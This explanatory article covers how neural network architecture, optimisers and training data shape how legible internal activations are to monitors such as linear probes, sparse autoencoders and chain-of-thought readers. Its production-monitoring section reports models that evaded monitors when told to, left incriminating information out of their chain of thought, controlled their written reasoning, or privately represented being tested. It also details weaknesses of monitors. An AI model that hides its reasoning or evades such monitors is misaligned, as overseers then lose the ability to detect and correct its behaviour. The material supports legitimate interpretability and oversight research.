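# How Neural Network Architecture Affects What Monitors Can Read in Internal Representations

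## What makes a network's internal states readable to a monitor?

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers it computes internally for a particular input are its activations. They hold whatever the network has computed about the input so far, but as thousands of coordinates to which nobody assigned a meaning. A monitor is a person, program or model that reads a system's activations, or the reasoning it writes out as text, to detect errors or unwanted behaviour. Legibility is how easily and reliably a given kind of monitor can recover what an internal state represents. It depends on the monitor because one method can easily interpret activations that another can't.

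Engineers may have some control over legibility because they choose the network's architecture, which consists of its layers, the operations inside them and the connections between them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) describes architectural progress today as mostly trial and error, and suggests that studying network internals could link particular design choices to their effects on behaviour. Whether those choices also have predictable effects on legibility is a narrower question, and answering it requires some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

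### One token through a transformer

We can follow the last word of the text "The capital of France is" through a language model, which handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing model internals, gives formulas for the steps of this computation.

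The model looks up "is" in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. That row becomes the starting value of a vector x, often several thousand numbers long. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer then adds to it twice:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "is", a head takes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at each position up to that point, and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function then turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and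 adds the result to the stream at "is". If "France" gets a weight of 0.8, most of what the head adds at "is" comes from "France".

Transformers need a way to encode word order. Older ones added a position vector to the embedding. Modern ones typically use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to token position and adds no position term to the residual stream.

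The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron. Its incoming weights determine which pattern activates it, and its outgoing weights determine which vector it adds to the stream when active. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A competent model gives "Paris" the highest probability.

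Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, ignoring the normalisation steps that rescale it along the way. An analyst can therefore estimate how much a given head or neuron added to the score for a word such as "Paris". This would be much harder if layers overwrote the vector, so even this basic design choice affects how readable the network is.

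### What the architecture fixes and what training decides

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Before training, the architecture fixes the number of layers and heads, the width of the residual stream, the attention formula, the positional encoding, the nonlinear function and the rule that a token cannot attend to later ones. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them to improve prediction, which determines whether any head attends from "is" to "France" and which direction in the stream represents what.

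Training data alone rarely determine which solution a model learns. Suppose a model has to fit the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all three, and so does the cubic y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the cubic gives 9. An inductive bias is a tendency, built in by architecture or training method, to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A model whose architecture can represent only straight lines has to learn the line. A model with room for cubic terms could learn either curve, but a training method that rewards having few non-zero coefficients will also lead it to the line. Someone who saw only the trained models could not tell whether the architecture or the training method was responsible.

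Two networks can also give the same output for every input, including new ones, and still arrange their activations differently. The difference in arrangement is what matters for a monitor that reads activations.

### How monitors read a system

The oldest method is to look at single neurons and note what activates them. Barez and colleagues report that researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets and negation. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

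Two neurons are enough to show it. Their activations span a plane, and three features can share that plane if their directions stand 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is active, the state is (1, 0). Its dot product with A's direction is 1, and with B's or C's it is −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. When A and B are active together, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), and the state looks the same as when nothing is active. So the scheme works as long as features are rarely active together. Individual neurons are poor indicators of which feature is active. The first neuron, for example, has the value −0.5 for both B and C. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which leave room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions with much less interference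 than in this toy case.

A network's architecture may affect how readable its individual neurons are. In June 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported on their Transformer Circuits Thread that a different activation function, the softmax linear unit, raised the fraction of neurons that seemed to match a concept people understand.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations, so it reads a direction instead of a neuron. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version for a whole prompt, which multiplies each token's activation vector by the same learned weight vector, averages the results over all tokens, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it finds only properties that someone thought to look for.

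Sparse autoencoders are models trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. On the plane above, a successful autoencoder would have three dictionary entries, one each for A, B and C, even though there are only two neurons. Barez and colleagues discuss defects that these dictionaries have in practice, including entries that never activate, duplicate entries, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

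Neither tool explains how the network uses a feature. To find out, analysts use circuit analysis, which aims to identify the subset of components that carries out a given behaviour. They switch components off, or replace their activity with activity from another input, and check whether the behaviour changes. In an attention head, the query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on, so analysts can study these two functions separately.

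Some newer tools translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in text and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without stating this in its output. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward truthful or readable text, so the team checked its case studies with independent methods.

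Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a simpler method that uses a single linear map for each layer. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each activation coordinate changes slightly, and the lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get the map (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the map picks out patterns that are each tied to a word and can be active even when that word never appears in the output.

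All of these methods require access to activations, and most require the weights too. Orgad and colleagues point out that outsiders therefore can't use them on many of the most powerful models, because the developers keep those models private. The exception is the chain of thought, the text many models write while working on a problem before they answer. Anyone who receives that text can read it, but it shows only what the model writes down.

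### Five measures of legibility

With so many ways to read a network, no single number can say how legible it is. Five measures recur in the research:

- Probe accuracy after controls. A flexible probe can succeed through its own learning capacity, so researchers also train it on random labels. If it learns those almost as well, its score on the real ones says little about the network. Other controls subtract what simpler signals already predict, as Carmichael's 2026 measure of observability does with output confidence and activation size.
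- Concepts per neuron, or how many unrelated things activate the same neuron.
- Circuit size: the number of components an analyst has to keep for a behaviour to survive when everything else is off.
- Stability across inputs. A reading method fitted on one kind of text may or may not work on another.
- Length of unread computation, meaning how many steps in a row the system can take between points that a person can read. Its formal version is opaque serial depth.

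These measures of readability can easily conflict. In the two-neuron plane, a linear probe detects each feature perfectly as long as the features occur one at a time, even though both neurons respond to more than one feature. A network might also give every concept its own neuron but use hundreds of them for each decision, which makes the circuit very large. And a model that writes out its reasoning after every short stretch of computation keeps the unread part short, however hard its activations are to interpret.

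How stable a monitor's readings are depends on the probe as much as on the network. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, did badly on long ones. One possible cause is averaging scores across tokens. Ten tokens that score 1 among 90 that score 0 give an average of 0.1, but the same ten in a prompt of 100,000 tokens give 0.0001 if the rest score 0. The team's MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average, and it did better on long prompts even though the model's activations were the same. Anyone who compares two architectures with only one kind of probe therefore risks mistaking the probe's limitations for a difference between the networks.

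High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the information. For example, a state might have two coordinates, where the output depends only on the first and the second happens to track the language of the prompt. A probe could recover the language perfectly, but setting the second coordinate to zero wouldn't change the output. For this reason, Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by removing or altering the direction that encodes it and checking whether behaviour changes.

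Whether a monitor needs to read information that the model uses depends on the monitor's job. A filter for dangerous requests can work if the signal it reads reliably correlates with such requests. Correlation isn't enough for a monitor meant to establish why a model acted as it did, because the monitor might report something the model represented but never acted on.

### What developers run in production

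Most activation monitors that developers have described deploying are probes, mainly because of cost. A second language model that checks every exchange can double the computing bill if it is as capable as the first, whereas a probe reuses activations the deployed model has already computed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

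The results of Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch cyber misuse. The researchers recommend a cascade, in which a probe decides the clear cases and a language model handles the uncertain ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The cascade did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

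Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a system that used one-fortieth of the compute of the baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. According to SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5 screen internal activations, then pass flagged traffic to a classifier for the final decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions activation classifiers for cyber abuse, which the company added with GPT-5.6.

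In one test, a probe outperformed a text monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small recurrent probe for a model by the company Reflection AI. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Running the probe on an extra GPU cut output by 0.6%. But language models labelled its training data by reading the conversations as text. The result therefore shows that a probe can quickly and accurately detect harm that is also visible in the text, but not whether it would find what a model leaves unwritten.

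OpenAI relies on classifiers that check a model's written reasoning and actions for misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this monitoring covers all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra in external deployment. It also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Mythos 5.1 is among the best of the models the company has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and that this is weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic is putting more emphasis on reading activations directly, partly out of concern that more reasoning will go unwritten.

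## Which directions in a network does its architecture single out?

Each neuron is one axis of activation space. Neurons are worth inspecting one at a time only if the architecture or the training favours these axes over other directions. In parts of a transformer, the architecture doesn't favour them, because an engineer could rotate the whole space and get a model with the same outputs. Other parts contain an operation that rules out such rotations.

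### Rotating an attention head

A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's input-output function unchanged. Attention heads have many such symmetries. A head averages value vectors, weighted by attention, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. For example, if two tokens have value vectors (2, 0) and (0, 4) and each gets an attention weight of 0.5, the average is (1, 2).

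Now rotate every value by 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a). The values become (0, 2) and (−4, 0), and their average is (−2, 1), which is just (1, 2) rotated by 90 degrees. If the output matrix first rotates its input back, the head adds the same vector to the residual stream as before. An engineer can absorb both rotations into the weights. In symbols, with the attention weights in a matrix A, the values in the rows of V, and a rotation R whose inverse is Rᵀ:

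A V W_out = A (V R)(Rᵀ W_out)

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, point out that any invertible map works here, including stretches as well as rotations, because only the product of the value and output matrices affects the result.

Queries and keys affect attention scores only through their dot products, which don't change when both are rotated together. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have the dot product 3 + 2 = 5. After a 90-degree rotation they become (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and their dot product is still 2 + 3 = 5. Doubling every query and halving every key would also leave the scores unchanged. In models without rotary positional encoding (RoPE), any shared rotation preserves the scores. With RoPE, the only rotations that do so are separate ones within pairs of coordinates, as Bento and Seabra (2026)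 derive in *Gauge Quant*.

Each of the 144 heads in the small GPT-2 model allows one rotation for queries and keys and another for values. A head has 64 dimensions, so each rotation has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 independent angles. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, put the total at 580,608 angles, or about 0.5% of the model's parameter count.

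So the architecture gives no reason to expect a single coordinate of a query, key or value to be meaningful. In the example above, the first coordinate of the first token's value is 2 in one model and 0 in the other, even though the two models behave identically. François and Ravera recommend working with the products of the paired matrices, which these rotations don't change.

### What an elementwise nonlinearity changes

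A common choice for the nonlinear function in the feed-forward part is ReLU, which sets each negative number to zero and leaves the rest alone. Take x = (1, −1):

- Applying ReLU directly gives (1, 0).
- Rotating by 90 degrees gives (1, 1), ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

The results differ, so the rotation no longer cancels. Swapping the two coordinates still cancels. The swap turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), ReLU gives (0, 1), and swapping back gives (1, 0). An engineer can therefore reorder neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's output, but can't mix them. With ReLU, an engineer can also double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. Bento and Seabra show that the gated feed-forward layers of newer models block rotations for the same reason.

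Researchers call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis, meaning a set of directions in activation space that the architecture or the optimiser treats differently from other directions. This is a reason to examine those directions first, but people may not be able to interpret them.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) tested whether a network can adapt when its layers are rotated. The experiment used an image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The researchers applied a random rotation to one layer just before its nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained everything after it, then did the same to the next layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell by about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

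The axes matter, but the neurons in a symmetric layer can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes, so the architecture doesn't determine which neuron gets which feature. The random starting weights do, according to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026). Brown and colleagues looked for the best one-to-one matching between the neurons of separately trained networks, and found that the match hardly improved even when they made the networks 32 times wider. A label such as "neuron 512 responds to negation" therefore applies to only one trained model, and a developer who retrains from a new random start has to label the neurons again. Brown and colleagues did get much closer matches, though, by copying the first two blocks from an earlier model and freezing them, and *Beyond Structural Symmetries* describes asymmetries in a layer that push separate training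 runs toward the same assignment.

A recent theorem suggests that more agreement is possible. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks whose activations are related by a linear map (plus a constant shift) at two adjacent layers. If the task depends on a neuron's nonlinearity, that neuron must have a counterpart in the other network, up to reordering and rescaling. The idea behind the proof is that a ReLU neuron puts a kink in the function where its input crosses zero, and no linear map can remove the kink or move it onto a different axis. The theorem covers only neurons needed for the task. Wide networks have many others, which may partly explain why Brown and colleagues saw so little matching.

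Spare neurons also weaken the relationship between what a network computes and how its activations are arranged. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of parameter symmetries can change the activations only by adding neurons whose effects cancel out downstream, duplicating neurons, and rescaling them. These changes were enough for the team to build networks that computed exactly the same function, but in which the similarities between activation vectors for different inputs were nearly uncorrelated from one network to another. Conversely, networks that solved the same small logic task with different functions could have highly correlated similarities.

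Duplication and rescaling don't harm a linear probe, because they preserve the information. Added neurons are more of a problem, since a probe may detect a property in them that the output never depends on.

Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which choosing the network with the smallest weights removes this ambiguity. A ReLU neuron with incoming weight 4 and outgoing weight 1 has the same effect on the output as one with weights 2 and 2, but the squared weights sum to 17 in the first case and 8 in the second. Choosing the smaller sum fixes the scale, and the size of each feature in the activations then reflects how much it contributes to the output. Common training methods penalise large weights but aren't guaranteed to reach the minimum.

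### Moving the privileged basis

All this shows that an elementwise function makes the axes different. It doesn't show that training will put activations there. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this by moving the privileged basis somewhere else. Ordinary tanh squashes each coordinate of a vector into the range from −1 to 1. Bird's version measures the vector along a different set of directions b₁, b₂ and so on, squashes those measurements, and adds the results back together. For perpendicular directions the formula is

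f(x) = Σ tanh(x · bᵢ) bᵢ

Activations should line up with the new directions if the activation function caused them to line up with neurons, and should stay on the original axes if something else did.

The networks were small autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Bird trained them on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR, and examined middle layers of 10 or 24 neurons. To keep other influences out, Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, and the main model had no activation function before the layer under study. The method rotates a cone through each plane spanned by two privileged directions and measures the share of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. In the main tests, the cone extended about 26 degrees from its central axis. Clustering along the privileged directions produces regular peaks in this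 share.

Such peaks appeared only after training, at the moved directions. In a direct comparison on a 10-neuron digit model, sweeps based on the original axes or on random directions found almost nothing.

This is good evidence that the activation function can determine where activations gather, at least in small networks. It is harder to predict whether they will gather on the privileged directions or away from them. When these directions formed a simplex (25 evenly spread directions in 24 dimensions, for example), the small models' activations lay as far from them as possible, while the large models' activations lay on them. Sets with many more directions than dimensions gave mixed results. Bird also found individual directions that seemed to respond to sky and water, to vehicles, or to eyes, but picked these by hand and describes the interpretations as subjective.

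A follow-up, Bird's *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), asks whether clusters form at all without a privileged basis. It compares ordinary tanh with an isotropic version, which squashes the length of the whole vector and leaves its direction alone:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x / ‖x‖

Ordinary tanh and the isotropic version agree exactly along the original axes but differ elsewhere. For example, ordinary tanh turns (2, 1) into (0.96, 0.76), which bends the vector toward the diagonal, while the isotropic version gives (0.87, 0.44), which points the same way as the input. When everything else in the autoencoders was held fixed, ordinary tanh tended to produce discrete clusters arranged around the axes, and the isotropic version tended to leave a smooth spread. Bird also compared variants of leaky ReLU, which has quite a different shape, and concluded that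 the function's symmetry is the main predictor of which pattern appears.

Clustering may hurt performance, since networks with more of it reconstructed images less accurately in preliminary results. Bird also warns that isotropic networks could be harder to audit, because many interpretability tools depend on separate clusters. That is plausible, but the experiments examined how activations are distributed, and a probe might still easily read activations that are spread smoothly.

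### Axes in the residual stream

Nothing like ReLU acts on the residual stream. Layers read from it and write to it through full matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix to match would leave the network's output unchanged, though the normalisation steps complicate this slightly. A feature should then point in an arbitrary direction, with its strength spread over all coordinates. In a stream 1,280 numbers wide, each coordinate would typically carry about 1/√1,280, or 3%, of the feature's strength.

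In real transformers, however, some coordinates do stand out. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect at Anthropic in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They measured it with kurtosis, which is higher when a few values are extreme. Numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3, and activations measured along arbitrary directions should too. The model's activations had a much higher kurtosis, but randomly rotating them reduced it to almost exactly 3.

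They then eliminated suspects:

- Layer normalisation, in its standard form, treats coordinates separately. A version that works the same way in any rotated basis left the outliers in place.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour some coordinates. But rotating the finished model changed its loss less than a new random seed would.
- Training with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers did no harm to performance. The outliers vanished from the stream, and appeared instead in the basis in which the layers did their computing.

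The remaining possible cause was the optimiser, Adam, which is a standard choice for transformers. Adam scales the update to each weight by that weight's own history of gradients. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent steps along the line of (3, 1), but Adam's first step is roughly along the line of (1, 1). If the coordinates were rotated so that the whole gradient lay along one of them, Adam would follow the gradient exactly. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues attributed the effect to Adam only provisionally, since they had not trained a model without it.

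Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared optimizers on a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent and momentum. Without Adam, the model took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so it would be impractical to train a large model this way just to reduce outliers in its coordinates. *S2D* (2026) cites further work in which making Adam less adaptive reduced the outliers.

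Changing the optimiser late in training seems to matter less. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with a newer optimiser, Muon, while fine-tuning models for eight benchmarks. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four, Adam gave slightly lower values on two, and the other two were nearly tied. Fine-tuning starts from weights that earlier training has already shaped, so this is weak evidence of what Muon would do if used from the start.

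It would be a mistake to dismiss the outlier coordinates as noise. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) finds that in a set of modern models they generally help predict common tokens. *S2D* treats their extreme size as an unnecessary by-product of the optimiser. The two views are compatible if the model needs some direction for boosting common tokens and Adam is what places it along an axis. For a person reading coordinates one by one, this is a mixed blessing: a few of the residual stream's axes have a readable role, but it is a dull one, and the architecture did not put it there. (The related "massive activations" at particular tokens depend on attention as well.)

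### Giving attention heads a preferred direction

An engineer can add a preferred direction to a space when the architecture doesn't give it one. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam did this mainly to help optimisers that handle the rotational freedom in attention poorly. They add one random vector to every query and another to every value. They draw new vectors for each training batch and do not train them. The vectors added to queries have an average, b, of 0.5 in each of a head's 64 coordinates, and after training the model adds b instead of a random vector.

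Adding b to the query changes the attention score for a key k from q · k to (q + b) · k, which equals q · k + b · k. Whatever the query is, a token gets extra attention if its key points along b and less if its key points the opposite way. Because b is known in advance, an analyst can check which tokens a head favours without training a probe. The vector b cannot be learned, because it could then rotate along with the weights and restore the symmetry. It also has to vary between batches, because a head could still rotate around a single constant vector.

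The team trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 on 500 million tokens. For each head, they compared b with the keys of all 50,304 vocabulary tokens and recorded the highest cosine similarities (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Chance alone should produce a maximum of about 0.58. In models trained with ECD, an energy-conserving optimiser, the average top similarity was 0.73 with the added vectors and 0.49 without them.

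Not every head or model took up the new direction:

| Models with added vectors | Result against the chance level of 0.58 |
|---|---|
| ECD, PReLU activation | 97% of heads above it |
| ECD, GELU activation | 85–91% of heads above it, depending on seed and set-up |
| Adam, GELU, seed 42 | average top similarity 0.66 |
| SGD with momentum, GELU, seed 42 | average 0.48, below chance |
| SOAP, GELU, seed 42 | average 0.28, below chance |

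In a model with 144 heads, the GELU figures mean that 13 to 21 heads did no better than chance. The lowest shares came from seed 83 with query vectors alone and from seed 789 with both kinds of vector. Silverstein and colleagues report these shares for whole models, not by layer, so it is unclear whether the chance-level heads are concentrated in particular layers.

The aligned heads are fairly consistent in what they favour. All 12 ECD models analysed boosted words that start sentences, such as "Given" and "Considering", and 11 suppressed encoding errors and similar debris. In the four PReLU models, the top tokens did not overlap between seeds, although their categories were similar. A single reading for the whole network can mislead, because layers can differ. In the PReLU model with seed 123, debris was about 18 times rarer among the boosted tokens than among the suppressed ones at layer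 0, but about five times more common at layer 6. That model also did worse on a set of small logic puzzles than its counterpart without the added vectors.

Another reason for caution about deeper layers is that the check uses the vocabulary's tokens, while from the second layer onward a head receives a residual stream that also contains the output of earlier layers. The token lists are therefore most informative at the start of the network. Silverstein and colleagues leave the full residual stream to future work.

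The effect on validation loss depends on the optimiser. In the PReLU models, adding both kinds of vector improved ECD's average loss from 3.88 to 3.39 but worsened that of AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, from 3.38 to 3.53. With only the query vectors, which are the ones an analyst would read, AdamW's loss was 3.35. This suggests that developers might get the readable direction without changing optimiser, but a single seed of a small model is weak evidence.

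François and Ravera object to adding preferred directions at all, because doing so may obscure the relations between representations. They would rather rebuild attention around quantities that rotations don't affect, though they offer a mathematical framework and no experiments. Whether a monitor needs preferred directions depends on what it reads. Rotations preserve similarities between tokens, so measuring those requires no special axis, but interpreting a single coordinate requires a fixed one.

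### Which monitors depend on the axes?

A linear probe computes a score w · h from an activation vector h. Suppose someone replaces every h with Mh, where M is any invertible matrix. A probe with the weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw gives exactly the same score:

((M⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Mh) = wᵀM⁻¹Mh = w · h

A privileged basis makes no difference to an unregularised linear probe, because rotating the space leaves all the same classifiers available. For example, the probe (1, −1) gives the state (3, 1) a score of 2. If we rotate the space by 90 degrees, the state becomes (−1, 3), the probe becomes (1, 1), and the score is still 2.

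Most practical probes are regularised, meaning that training penalises large weights, and this can make their results depend on the coordinates used. The usual penalty, on the sum of squared weights, is unchanged by rotation but not by stretching. If a coordinate shrinks tenfold, the probe needs ten times the weight on it, which makes the penalty on that weight a hundred times larger. A penalty on the sum of absolute values also changes under rotation. For example, rotating the probe (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty from 1 to 1.41. Even without a penalty, a probe with fewer training examples than dimensions can fit them in many ways, and the scale of the coordinates can influence which fit it finds.

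The argument also assumes that somebody updates the probe, but developers have reasons to rotate models that are unrelated to monitoring. Bento and Seabra learn rotations that spread activations evenly over the coordinates, so that the model performs better when compressed to fewer bits. On LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights, this cut perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 11.16 to 5.45 on a short test passage, and it hardly changed the uncompressed model. A probe on the value vectors would fail after such a rotation until someone rotated its weights to match. Spreading activations evenly also works against anyone trying to read single coordinates.

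Neuron-by-neuron reading depends on the basis completely. If a feature lies on one axis of a 1,280-dimensional space, one number reveals it. After a random rotation each coordinate holds about 3% of it, mixed with pieces of every other feature, and no single number is of much use. So a privileged basis can help monitors that are restricted to a few coordinates:

- people or language models that label neurons by looking at what activates them;
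- sparse probes, which may use only a handful of neurons;
- circuit analysis that counts individual neurons as components, since a feature on one axis adds one neuron to the circuit and a spread-out feature adds many.

Sparse autoencoders learn their own directions, and rotating the activations doesn't change their reconstruction error, so in principle they don't need features to lie on axes. Stretching the activations along one coordinate does affect them, because a coordinate with very large values dominates the error.

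Aligning features with neurons would therefore do little directly to improve the probes that developers now deploy. But the invariance argument applies only to changes of coordinates in a given network. Replacing ordinary tanh with the isotropic version changes what the network can compute and how it trains, which might make probes work better or worse. Bird's experiments do not show whether it does. To find out, researchers would need to compare networks that differ only in the activation function, testing probes and single-neuron readings on the same concepts in both.

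## How much of the geometry is already present in the data?

A privileged basis affects which axes the activations line up with, but this is separate from the shape they form, because rotating a shape doesn't change it. Representation geometry is the arrangement of activation vectors for different inputs or concepts, and some of it recurs in models with very different architectures. Language models tend to place the months of the year on a circle and historical years along a curve, and a linear probe can recover the latitude and longitude of cities. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words appear near each other in text. If they are right, a developer who changes the architecture but not the data should expect many of the same shapes.

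### From word counts to vectors

Suppose we draw pairs of nearby words from a large body of text. Let P_ij be the probability of drawing words i and j together, and P_i the probability of drawing word i at all. If two words have nothing to do with each other, P_ij equals P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* records how far each pair departs from this:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

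If a pair occurs together 1.5 times as often as expected by chance, its value is (1.5 − 1)/1.25 = 0.4. An unrelated pair has a value of 0, and possible values range from −2 to 2.

Word embedding models such as word2vec are much simpler than transformers and learn one fixed vector w for each word. Training pulls the vectors of words that occur together closer and pushes those of unrelated words apart. Karkada and colleagues explain that the resulting vectors are close to those whose dot products best reproduce the matrix M*, so that w_i · w_j ≈ M*_ij.

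These vectors come from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers v that the matrix only rescales, so M*v = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, equal to √λ times that word's entry in v. A model that represents each word with d coordinates keeps the d coordinates with the largest eigenvalues.

### Why months form a circle

The main assumption is that M* depends only on how far apart two words are in meaning. January and February, for example, should occur together about as often, relative to chance, as June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves their M* value unchanged.

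On a cycle, translation symmetry makes each row of the matrix a copy of the row above, moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. If c_d is the value for words d steps apart, multiplying the matrix by a list v adds up shifted copies of v:

(M*v)_m = c_0 v_m + c_1 v_(m+1) + c_2 v_(m+2) + …

Now let v be a wave, v_m = e^(2πikm/n), which completes k full turns over the n words. Shifting this wave by d places multiplies every entry by the same number, e^(2πikd/n). Every term in the sum is then a multiple of v, so the total is too, which makes v an eigenvector. Because c_d is the same in both directions round the cycle, the imaginary parts cancel and the eigenvalue is

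λ_k = Σ c_d cos(2πkd/n)

These waves are called Fourier modes. The waves with k and n − k turns have the same eigenvalue and can be combined into one cosine and one sine. Plotting the cosine against the sine gives a circle.

The four seasons are a small enough case to do by hand. Say that M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. The row for spring is (1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4), and the formula gives

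- λ_0 = 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9
- λ_1 = λ_3 = 1 + 0 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.9
- λ_2 = 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3

The wave with k = 0 is constant, so it gives every season the same coordinate and disappears once we subtract the average. The two waves with eigenvalue 0.9 give a circle of radius √(2 × 0.9/4) ≈ 0.67. The last wave alternates between plus and minus √(0.3/4) ≈ 0.27. The seasons therefore sit at

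- spring: (0.67, 0, 0.27)
- summer: (0, 0.67, −0.27)
- autumn: (−0.67, 0, 0.27)
- winter: (0, −0.67, −0.27)

As a check, the dot product of spring and summer is −0.075 before rounding, and the dot product of spring and autumn is −0.375. These equal the original values, 0.4 and 0.1, minus the average entry of the matrix, 0.475.

Because the times of year lie on a circle, a probe needs at least two directions to read them. A probe that uses only the first coordinate separates spring from autumn but gives 0 for both summer and winter.

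With twelve months there are more waves. If co-occurrence fades smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the circle dominates and the next wave bends it into a saddle. Years don't wrap round, so they form an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can recover a word's position from the first r coordinates. The squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for positions along a line and 1/√r for positions on a map, so a map needs many more coordinates for the same precision.

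### Symmetries other than cycles

The seasons can be shifted by zero, one, two or three places. One shift followed by another is also a shift, and every shift can be undone by a shift. A set of transformations with these properties is called a group.

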